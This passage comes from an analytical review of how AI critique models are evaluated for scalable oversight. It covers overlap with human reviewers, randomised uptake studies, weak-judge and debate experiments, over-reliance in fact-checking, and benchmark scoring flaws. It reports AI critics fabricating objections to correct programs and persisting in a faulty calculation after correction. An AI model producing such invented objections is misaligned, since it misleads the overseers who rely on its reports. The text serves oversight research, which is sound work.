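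Acceptance is an unreliable standard. The machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An accurate score or a correct verdict is also little evidence that the criticisms behind it are sound.

### Why overlap with human reviewers is a weak yardstick

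Liang and colleagues' measure, overlap with human reviewers, is based on the criticisms themselves, but it is a limited test of an AI reviewer because human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare criticisms and corrected the results for its estimated error rate. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%.

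These figures show that an AI reviewer agrees with a person about as often as another person does, but they don't show that its reviews are as good. Suppose a paper has 20 real flaws, and two reviewers who make no false criticisms each describe five of them at random. On average they will share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 flaws, so each covers 25% of the other's points. A poor reviewer could reach a similar figure by making one or two stock complaints that most reviewers make and inventing the rest. Measuring overlap, like scoring against a fixed list of flaws, also gives an expert no credit for finding a fatal flaw that nobody else noticed.

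Kim and colleagues' data support this argument. Of the models' criticisms that human reviewers also made, 84.4% were correct, compared with 81.8% of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Whether a human reviewer made the same point is therefore a very poor guide to whether a model's criticism is correct. It is a slightly better guide to overall quality, since 54.8% of the shared criticisms and 48.1% of the others were correct, significant and well supported.

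The result also depends on what counts as a match. If any two comments on the same part of a paper count, a second human reviewer covers 43.8% of the first one's criticisms and an AI reviewer covers 64.2%. This looser rule could make AI reviewers appear to agree with people much more than people agree with each other. For 83.0% of the human criticisms, at least one of three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but for only 46.3% did any of them make the same complaint.

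Agreement between AI reviewers is no more reliable as a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and found that 20.9% of pairs were similar when both reviewers were AI, compared with 3.4% when both were people. Differences in the number of criticisms per review exaggerate this gap. If two reviewers made exactly the same points, about 24% of pairs would match if each reviewer made 4.2 criticisms (the models' average), but only 11% if each made 8.8. Even so, AI reviewers repeat each other far more than people do, so a second AI reviewer adds less than its number of comments suggests.

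### Code review

The same difficulty affects comparisons of code reviews. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 proposed changes to Java and Python projects that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many issues they had not mentioned, about 40% of which were meaningful.

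The 10% figure would be a poor result if a second engineer usually repeated most of the first one's suggestions, but not if engineers' suggestions overlap as little as scientists' do. A second human review of the same changes would have shown how much they overlap. The 40% figure is easier to interpret. Some of ChatGPT's additional comments were useful, but a developer would have had to sort them from a larger number that were not.

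Other comparisons lack a proper human baseline. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study of about 4,000 model-written comments from the software company Atlassian and 1,000 human-written comments from open-source projects. The model commented more on bugs and maintainability, while people commented more on broader questions of design. This difference may be due to the projects as much as the reviewers, since the two sets of comments were on different code.

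In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), expert developers assessed model-written reviews of ten pieces of the company's code. They liked some suggestions, such as more meaningful variable names, and found others irrelevant or completely wrong. The survey showed them only the model's reviews, so we can't tell from it whether a colleague would have done better within the model's 50-word limit.

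Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) appreciated a model's completeness and precision, but several saw it only in a supporting role. One gave more weight to feedback from co-workers, who also need to understand the code. A colleague who reviews a program learns how it works and shares responsibility for it. Even a blind comparison of good human and model reviews would miss these benefits, because it rates only the written critiques.

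## Whether critiques help an evaluator judge better

The main purpose of a critique is to help someone judge an answer, so the most direct test for oversight is whether evaluators judge more accurately with the critique than without it. Researchers give the critique to some evaluators, withhold it from others, and compare both groups' judgements with the truth. A critique can pass this test even if evaluators dislike it or it misses some flaws.

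The test needs sound answers as well as flawed ones, because an experiment with only flawed answers can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of believing complaints. An evaluator who believes all critiques will correctly reject the insecure file-access function, even if the only complaint is the false one about "..". The same evaluator will wrongly reject the sound version, which uses `realpath` and `commonpath`.

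A more direct test would compare two models, one trained on judgements made with critiques and one trained on judgements made without them. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They warn that this assumption could fail, because critics may remove some human biases while adding new and more consistent ones.

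### Misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. For each question there were three summaries:

- one by the best model, which also wrote the critiques;
- one by a person doing the task honestly;
- one by the same person, written to mislead and containing a flaw that was hard to detect.

Evaluators saw each kind of summary with or without help, giving six conditions. Six people worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the text before. Those with help saw up to eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, sorted by the model's own helpfulness score. They could click on a critique to adopt it and then edit the wording.

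People with help found about 50% more critiques and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and the average rating of the model's summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, but people also found more flaws that were major or critical.

These results alone don't show that the help was good. An evaluator who sees eight complaints may accept some that are false, which would also produce more critiques and lower ratings. Saunders and colleagues therefore used the misleading summaries, whose authors had recorded the flaw they intended. The authors checked whether each evaluator had found that flaw and judged whether the other critiques were valid:

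| Result for misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of the evaluator's critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A false but persuasive critique can make an evaluator more critical, but it can't make the evaluator name a flaw the critique doesn't mention. The rise from 27% to 45% is therefore evidence that the critiques helped. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in novel critiques is well within the margin of error.

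People wrote more critiques with help, but the share that were valid hardly changed. By these figures, the number of invalid critiques per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, so help increased valid and invalid critiques by broadly similar proportions. Whether that improves an evaluator's overall judgement depends on how much weight they give each critique, which the experiment did not test. Saunders and colleagues had first tried asking people to compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

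The experiment's setup also made critiques more likely to help. The researchers chose long passages to see a larger effect, and told people to read only as much as they needed. Someone who had read the whole passage might have benefited less. Even with critiques, people missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

### Answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques could reveal problems that an evaluator had missed. They had contractors re-examine answers previously rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. Contractors who saw a critique found a substantial problem in 24% of the answers that CriticGPT flagged. Without critiques, second contractors gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a rating that indicated a substantial problem.

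Selection alone could explain the gap, because only the 24% figure is limited to flagged answers. Suppose CriticGPT flagged 25 of every 100 answers, including all 6 that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. Then 24% of the flagged answers would be marked down even if reading the critique made no difference. If CriticGPT flagged 90 of every 100 answers, selection could raise the rate only to about 7%, and the critiques would have to explain the rest.

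A fairer experiment would show the critique to a random half of the contractors who review flagged answers. It would also need an independent check of the problems they report, because a contractor may lower a rating over a flaw that doesn't exist.

Even if selection explains the whole difference, the flags could still be useful, because a company that can afford to re-review only some of its training data would find more problems by starting with the flagged answers. McAleese and colleagues found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest also increased the chance of catching a problem and reduced the number of invented problems.

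### Choosing the program that works

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known truth, and the result was disappointing. They used hard programming problems similar to those in CodeContests, where a set of tests shows whether a program works. The procedure had four steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote many programs for each problem.
2. The researchers paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed.
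3. A critic wrote one critique of each program.
4. A contractor had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct, without running any code.

Critiques produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because it used less computation. For problems this hard, they had to generate many programs to find a correct one, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs in the failing programs. The critic was also an early version, without the search method that later made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive.

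The design was also demanding because contractors saw critiques of both programs, so they could learn little from complaints alone. A critic that finds fault with everything would give them two lists of problems, and they would have to work out which list was true without running the code.

The result is compatible with CriticGPT's high catch rate on planted bugs, since those programs were short and came mostly from ordinary requests. But it shows that success on such bugs may not carry over to problems that are hard for the critic itself. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more informative as models improved, because contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, leaving plenty of room for a better critic to help.

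### Weaker models as evaluators

Recent experiments often use a weaker model as the evaluator, to represent a person supervising a more capable system. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The same model then acted as a critic. Unlike the critic in Saunders and colleagues' study, it could agree with the answer. A weaker model decided whether the answer was correct.

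The table shows how much one critique improved the weaker model's verdicts compared with seeing the answer alone. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so always giving the same verdict scores badly. The last two columns show how often the evaluator did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

| Critic and evaluator | Task | Gain in points | Checked without critique | Checked with critique |
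|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | −1.6 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | 61% | 25% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 are not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps when two conditions hold: the critic must be better than the evaluator at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the evaluator must check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs, this is a plausible hypothesis more than an established rule.

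The GPT-OSS evaluator was much less thorough when it had a critique to read. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The evaluator made a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Claude Opus supplied all the labels for checking, and no human spot-checked them, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too large to dismiss as noise.

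The researchers also tested full debates, in which the strong model defended its answer and the critic replied. Debates improved macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over the defence alone for the first three pairs, but made no significant difference for the other two. In those first three pairs, the later speeches added almost nothing to the critic's first assessment.

A critique helps less when the evaluator would have done better alone. The first pair's original instructions told the evaluator to be suspicious of the answer's author and to construct its own checks. With simpler instructions, the evaluator did better alone, and the gain from one critique fell from 18.5 points to 10.1. With the original instructions and a larger evaluator, the gain was 4.6. Macro-F1 with the critique was about 85 out of 100 in all three setups.

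In the three successful pairs, evaluators with a critique scored within 3 points of the critic. They would have done about as well by copying its verdicts. These gains show that evaluators can benefit from a better critic, but they are weak evidence that evaluators can catch its mistakes.

### Objections to correct answers

Elasky and colleagues published how often each critic accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, as shares of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers gives the critics' error rates:

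| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it accepted | Right answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Code | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% |

Every critic was more likely to miss a bad answer than to reject a good one. Jin and Chen's code reviewers, by contrast, often rejected correct programs. The option to agree may partly explain the difference, but the models and instructions also differed.

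Elasky and colleagues call the rejections of right answers "fabricated objections." In one example, a critic worked through a correct program by hand but left out the line that lowers a counter at the end of each step, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The program's author pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the faulty calculation.

Such a calculation looks convincing to an evaluator that can't run the program. Elasky and colleagues think this is why critics fabricated more objections to programs than to puzzle solutions. Each puzzle comes with several worked examples, which make an invented rule easier to expose. But no model worked on both tasks, so the difference could also be due to the models. Critics also fabricated objections to puzzle solutions. One critic worked out the right solution, misread a 6 in the submitted grid as a 7, and rejected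 an answer identical to its own.

### When help lowers accuracy

A critique can make an evaluator less accurate if the evaluator trusts it too much. The best evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers rated the factual accuracy of individual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The assistant did more than critique, because it could also confirm that a sentence was true.

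The researchers divided the workers into ten groups, nine of which saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, and shows how often workers were right:

| What workers saw | Assistant's verdict was right | Assistant's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
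| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Showing workers the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Workers relied on them too much despite several warnings that the assistant could be mistaken. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, and it was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences. Showing two opposing cases, one for each verdict, had no significant effect.

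Whether over-reliance matters overall depends on how often the assistant is right:

change in accuracy = P(right) × gain when right − P(wrong) × loss when wrong

The assistant was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a loss of 22.5 percentage points when it is wrong would cancel out a gain of 15 points when it is right. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, even a 60-point loss wouldn't cancel out that gain. An evaluator can therefore do well by trusting an assistant on easy cases, but oversight is most needed on hard ones. Jain and colleagues likewise found that the best kind of help for the full set of 1,918 sentences was not the best for the low-confidence ones.

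The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made workers significantly less accurate than they were with no help. An experiment on inexperienced evaluators may therefore overstate how much experienced ones would benefit.

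If these results apply to critiques, a critic should give evaluators something they can check and leave the verdict to them. For the file-access function, it could supply the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt", which the evaluator could test instead of trusting the critic.

A shared critique may also make evaluators' errors more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, and their scores may have been close because the critique pointed out real problems. But if a critique leads everyone to the same mistake, asking more people won't correct it. Shared evidence doesn't necessarily cause this problem. Jain and colleagues' workers were right 75.1% of the time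 individually and 84.5% by majority vote when they saw the same quotations.

### Acting on a comment

Counting how often people act on a critique is much easier than finding out whether they were right to do so. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments on a program, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. One developer acts on 45 right comments and 5 wrong ones, while another acts on 35 right and 15 wrong. Both have an uptake of 50%, but the second developer chose no better than picking at random and made three times as many bad changes.

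How often people adopt wrong advice does not directly measure harm either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's suggested answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, 61.0% still adopted its suggestion. Yet accuracy on these questions was no lower than among people who saw no suggestions, and may have been slightly higher. Presumably, many who adopted a wrong suggestion would have answered wrongly anyway.

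People can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the wrong AI scores that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, but the paper counts only 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, as misdirected. Scoring the videos themselves first may have protected the experts.

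*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), the largest randomised study of uptake, tested critiques of peer reviews. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews for the ICLR 2025 conference. Reviewers received the comments an hour after submitting a review, and could revise the review or ignore the comments. Random assignment separates the effect of the comments from changes that reviewers would have made anyway.

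According to a summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of reviewers updated their reviews. The updated reviews were 80 words longer, and people judged them more informative. Reviewers also engaged more in the later discussion with authors. The comments clearly changed what reviewers did, but it is less certain that the reviews became more informative, because Goldberg and colleagues found that people rate a review more highly even when the only change is added padding. These results also don't show that reviewers judged the papers more accurately, since that would require a trusted verdict on each paper.

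Data from code review has the same limitation. Trębacz and colleagues report 52.7% uptake for OpenAI's reviewer, but that figure includes any changes that made the code worse. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen such changes. To measure the benefit, a company could withhold the comments from a random selection of code changes and compare how many bugs appear later with and without them. It could also have experts label a sample of comments as right or wrong, then report the uptake for each group.

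## What critique benchmarks measure

Experiments with evaluators are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on benchmarks to compare many critics. A benchmark gives every critic the same questions and answers and uses the resulting critiques to compute a score. Critiques are hard to grade automatically, so some benchmarks don't grade them.

### Scoring only the verdict

Two benchmarks, both called CriticBench, use verdict matching. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests critics on about 3,000 answers to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions about common misconceptions. The critic analyses each answer, explains any flaws and then says whether the answer is correct. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same method on about 3,800 answers from 15 datasets. Both benchmarks score only the final verdict,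 so a critique with a wrong explanation scores as well as one with a right explanation if their verdicts match.

Luo and colleagues argue that the verdict can serve as a proxy for the analysis, because earlier research found that models that reason accurately tend to reach accurate answers. Lin and colleagues give practical reasons: detailed criteria don't carry over from one task to another, human annotation is expensive, and GPT-4 makes mistakes as a grader and can't fairly grade itself.

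The argument from earlier research is weaker for verdicts than for ordinary answers. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation is unlikely to reach the right number, but a critic that reasons incorrectly still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict, since there are only two. Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in 40% of wrong answers and guesses on the rest. Its verdicts on wrong answers will be right 70% of the time, and three in seven of those will be lucky guesses.

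The choice of formula can also make a poor critic look good. Lin and colleagues use an F1 score for identifying wrong answers, which make up 51.6% of their set. A critic that called every answer wrong would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.516 × 1 / (0.516 + 1) = 0.68

Lin and colleagues tested 15 models with worked examples in the instructions, and only GPT-4 beat this score, with 0.86. Two models that other researchers had trained specifically as critics scored 0.65 and 0.61 without examples. Lin and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, which scores 0.51, but rejecting everything takes no more judgment and scores much higher.

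*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) scores a critic by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. A critic that rejects everything scores zero because its accuracy on right answers is zero.

### An audit of the critiques behind the verdicts

Before building *RealCritic*, their benchmark based on revision, Tang, Li and colleagues checked whether verdict matching picks out good critiques. They had Qwen2.5-72B critique solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Graduate students then compared each critique with a correct solution and labelled it good or poor:

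| | Matching verdict | Non-matching verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |

These percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques (split 68, 18, 32 and 5), although the paper mentions only 100 problems. Verdict matching passed 86% of the poor critiques (26.0/30.1) and 79% of the good ones (55.3/69.9). On these labels, a matching verdict is almost no evidence of a critique's quality.

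Of the low-quality critiques, 86% passed as high quality, but Tang, Li and colleagues incorrectly give this figure as about 30%. Low-quality critiques made up about 30% of all critiques and 32% of those that passed.

However, the comparison between 86% and 79% depends on an odd definition of a poor critique. When a verdict was wrong, the students labelled the critique poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved every step of a wrong solution and then called the solution correct would therefore count as good. If all critiques with wrong verdicts count as poor instead, every good critique passes, and so do 58% of the poor ones (32 of 55). This count seems fairer, although it could unfairly penalize a critic that noticed a real gap in a solution with the right final answer.

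Under either definition, 32 of the 100 critiques with correct verdicts were poor. Each either rejected a wrong solution without identifying its real error or accepted a correct one while claiming that one of its steps was wrong. The 95% interval for this share is roughly 23% to 42%, and it applies to one critic on one kind of problem.

Verdict matching could still rank critics correctly if this share were about the same for all of them, but an audit of a single critic can't show whether it is.

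*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* suggests a way to test any scoring method. The researchers had language models alter good human critiques, one property at a time, to make them inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive. A sound measure of quality should score each altered version lower than the original. Verdict matching would give every version full marks if the verdict stayed the same.

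### Solving the problem instead of examining the answer

Verdict scores, like revision scores, may mostly measure how well critics solve problems, because a critic can solve the problem itself and compare its final answer with the one it is judging.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest this concern is serious. Across their 15 models, the rank correlation between solving the problems and judging the answers is 0.81, calculated from the published scores. The main exception is Phi-2, a small model trained largely on textbook-like material. It solved 45% of the problems, about as many as Mistral-7B (47%), but scored only 26 for judging the answers, compared with Mistral-7B's 56. Without Phi-2, the correlation is 0.89.

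Luo and colleagues also found that critics were less accurate on questions whose answers models were unsure of. When judging their own answers, models of all sizes did little better than chance on questions about misconceptions, but larger models did better on school mathematics. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model with a false belief gives a wrong answer and then approves it because of the same belief, whereas it can catch a slip in a calculation by checking again.

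There is also evidence that judging solutions involves more than solving problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. People had already labelled each step as right or wrong. On nearly all the problems, a model judged more steps correctly than it had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two counts equal, so on those problems the models must have rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

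Verdict scores reflect some skill at checking, but a critic could still score high mainly by solving the problems itself. For scalable oversight, the most informative problems are those the critic can't solve alone. A benchmark could report each critic's results on these problems separately, alongside the critic's problem-solving score.

### Answers unlike those critics will see

Most of the answers in Lin and colleagues' benchmark came from versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the best came from GPT-4. Critics now have to review the work of much stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to find. Lin and colleagues found that critics judged weak models' answers more accurately, possibly because the errors were more obvious. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early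 mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution, so the result looks sound.

Lan and colleagues had annotators classify the errors in answers of different quality. Obvious errors made up 75% of the errors in low-quality answers and 20% in high-quality ones, while subtle errors made up 9% and 48%. But the average critique score was only slightly lower for high-quality answers, at 4.7 out of 10 compared with 5.1 for low-quality ones. Zeng, Luo and colleagues found that critics scored lowest on answers of medium quality, so better answers are not always harder to critique.

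Luo and colleagues chose answers that would be hard to critique. They searched 780,000 answers for convincing mistakes, such as the most common wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a faulty program that passed most of its tests. They also preferred questions that models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This selection helps to separate strong critics from weak ones, but the scores don't measure how well a critic would do on ordinary answers.

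Benchmarks often make about half the answers wrong, which can be far from the proportion in use. Suppose a critic rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones:

| Wrong answers in the set | Rejections that are correct | F1 | Harmonic mean of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The harmonic mean used in *Stepwise Think-Critique* has the advantage of not depending on the proportion of wrong answers. However, it does not show that five out of six of this critic's rejections are mistaken when only 5% of answers are wrong, which is what a user would notice first.

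The mix of right and wrong solutions can reverse how models rank. When half the solutions were wrong, Qwen2.5-72B-Math had the highest revision score in Tang, Li and colleagues' tests, followed by Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA-3.1-70B. On a separate set containing only wrong solutions, the order was reversed. The gaps were only a few points, but a reversal makes sense because models can earn points for leaving right answers alone only on the first set.

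### Wrong labels and incomplete references

Verdict matching also depends on the answer key. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck their labels, and people settled the cases where it disagreed. They found that some questions about dates had no correct option. A critic that pointed this out could lose marks under the original key.

Luo and colleagues suspected that some questions that models consistently got wrong had wrong answer keys, so they avoided selecting such questions. This probably removed some bad labels, but it also removed questions that were correctly labeled but very difficult.

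Wrong labels matter more as critics improve. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect critic scores 95%, and a critic that repeats the labeling errors can score higher. This hardly affects a comparison between critics that score 55% and 70%, but it could determine which critic ranks higher when the scores are 93% and 95%.

Labels for individual steps are expensive, so *Stepwise Think-Critique* gets them from GPT-5-mini. Its step-level scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-5-mini, and a critic loses marks if it flags an error that GPT-5-mini missed. Each solution has about 250 small steps to label, so the researchers limited the cost by using 240 solutions per benchmark, eight for each of 30 problems. The results for each benchmark therefore depend on only 30 problems, even though they cover about 60,000 labelled steps.

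Benchmarks that grade a critique's text have a similar problem when the reference critique omits a real flaw, as in the claim-matching example with the file-access function.

### Instructions that ask for a flaw

A good critic should report no flaws when an answer is correct. Asking a critic to identify and explain flaws can lead it to invent one. Luo and colleagues asked critics to look for any flaws and explain them before giving a verdict, although about half of the answers were correct.

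Small changes in the instructions can greatly change a critic's verdicts, and not always in the expected direction. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of the answers when asked only for a verdict, but 5% when asked for an analysis first. Jin and Chen found the opposite, with critics rejecting correct programs more often when they also had to explain and fix them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that including worked examples is always better, but their own results contradict this for verdicts. Five of the ten models they tested both ways did worse with examples than with a bare request for a verdict. GPT-3.5 fell from 69.9 to 59.9, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fell from 60.5 to 42.3. Llama 2's 60.5 is suspicious, because the model solved only 34% of the problems itself. It may have rejected most answers, which raises the F1 score on this benchmark.

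*RealCritic* lets critics mark a solution as correct by reporting −1 as the number of the first wrong step. In later rounds, however, critics are asked "Are you sure your critic is correct?" and told not to copy their earlier critiques. This pressures critics that were right the first time to change their answer, and three of the six models got steadily worse over the rounds. A benchmark could measure the effect of such pressure by using several wordings of the instructions and reporting how often each leads critics to report flaws in correct solutions.

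### Whether different measures rank critics alike

If verdicts, revisions and judge models all measured the same underlying quality, they should rank critics in roughly the same order. Papers seldom report how closely such rankings agree, but two publish enough scores to calculate it:

| Source | Measures compared | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Verdicts and revised answers | 15 | 0.56 |
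| Lin and colleagues | Solving alone and revised answers | 15 | 0.85 |
| Lan and colleagues | A judge model's scores for critiques, and agreement between the critic's and people's ratings of answers | 13 | 0.77 |

These correlations probably overstate how closely the measures agree for critics of similar ability, because the models range from very weak ones to GPT-4. Without GPT-4, the correlation between verdicts and revisions drops to 0.45. The samples are also small. With 15 models, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

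In Lin and colleagues' tests, each model revised the answers using its own critiques, so the quality of the revisions also depended on how well the model could solve the problems. Solving ability may fully explain the correlation between verdicts and revisions. After adjusting for it, models with better verdicts did not produce better revisions. The partial rank correlation is about −0.45, which could be due to chance.

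The F1 score favours critics that reject many answers, while the revision score can favour those that leave answers alone. Before revision, 48.4% of the answers were correct, and 11 of the 15 models lowered that share by revising. Phi-2 and the basic 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had the two worst verdict scores but came seventh and sixth for revision, probably because they found few flaws and so changed few answers.

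Lan and colleagues' two measures agree better, but with large exceptions. GPT-4 gave critiques by Qwen-14B and Mistral-7B almost the same average score (4.8 and 4.7 out of 10). When these models rated answers numerically, their ratings' correlation with human ratings was 14 for Qwen-14B and 44 for Mistral-7B, where 100 is perfect agreement.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether better-scoring critiques lead to better revisions. They gave one model, InternLM2-20B, critiques of mathematics and programming answers from three sources:

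| Source of the critiques | Judge model's score | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | 7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.5 | 10% |
| References revised by people | 8.0 | 51% |

The order is the same in both columns, which Lan and colleagues take as support for their scores. But a rise of more than five points on the judge model's scale came with 3 percentage points more correct answers, while the last half point came with 40 more. InternLM2's 7.5 may be a mistake, since its other published averages imply about 5.0. The references may also have helped by giving away some of the answers, since GPT-4 could see the correct answers when it drafted them.

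A model with a respectable critique score may still revise its answers no better with its own critiques than without them. Averaged over the models that Lan and colleagues tested, 13.0% of mathematics and programming answers were correct after the models revised them using their own critiques, compared with 14.4% when they revised without a critique.

None of these comparisons includes human ratings of the critiques, which would show whether any automatic measure matches what people value. More studies could at least test the same critics in several ways. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) evaluates critics both through revised answers to 2,500 prompts and on older critique benchmarks. Doing this for dozens of critics would give a much better estimate of how closely the measures agree.

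### Whether a score predicts usefulness in training

A critic that does well on a benchmark might still provide a poor training signal. The most direct way to test this would be to train copies of the same model with different critics and compare the results with the critics' benchmark scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, comparing different ways of using the same judge models.

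In this study, a judge model grades an answer to a medical or scientific question against a list of criteria. For each criterion, it gives a verdict and may write a "critique", here a short explanation of whether the answer meets the criterion. Only the verdicts affect training. Their weighted total is the answer's reward, and the model is trained by comparing the rewards of eight answers to the same question.

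Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the judgements in three ways:

- **Accuracy.** They compared the verdicts with labels from three stronger models.
- **Consistency.** Another model checked whether each critique supported its verdict.
- **Stability.** They repeated each judgement five times, and also tested whether the verdict changed under stricter or more lenient instructions.

They then trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using either a weaker judge model (Qwen2.5-3B) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B). Four tests of the trained models gave 16 comparisons. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the published results:

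| What the judge model wrote | Weaker judge model | Stronger judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Verdict only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Verdict, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |

Putting the verdict first gave the best result, or tied for it, in 12 of the 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge model but only four of the eight with the stronger one. Writing the critique first was no better than writing none, with seven wins, eight losses and a tie.

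Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge model may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict. This fits the large difference between the two judge models, but it doesn't explain why writing a critique after the verdict would be better than writing none, since the critique can't change a verdict the model has already given. Asking for a critique might still change how the model reaches its verdict, or the apparent benefit might be noise.

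In this comparison, the quality measures mostly agreed with the training results. Verdict-first judgements were the most accurate in five of eight settings and more consistent than critique-first ones in seven. They were also more lenient, accepting more answers that met a criterion but catching fewer that didn't. However, *RTLReviewBench* found that reasoning before the verdict greatly improved reviews of chip designs, so putting the verdict first is not a safe general rule.

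The measures gave conflicting results when Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger judge model. But that judge model's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Across both judge models, the critiques matched the ratings less well than they matched the verdicts in seven of eight cases.

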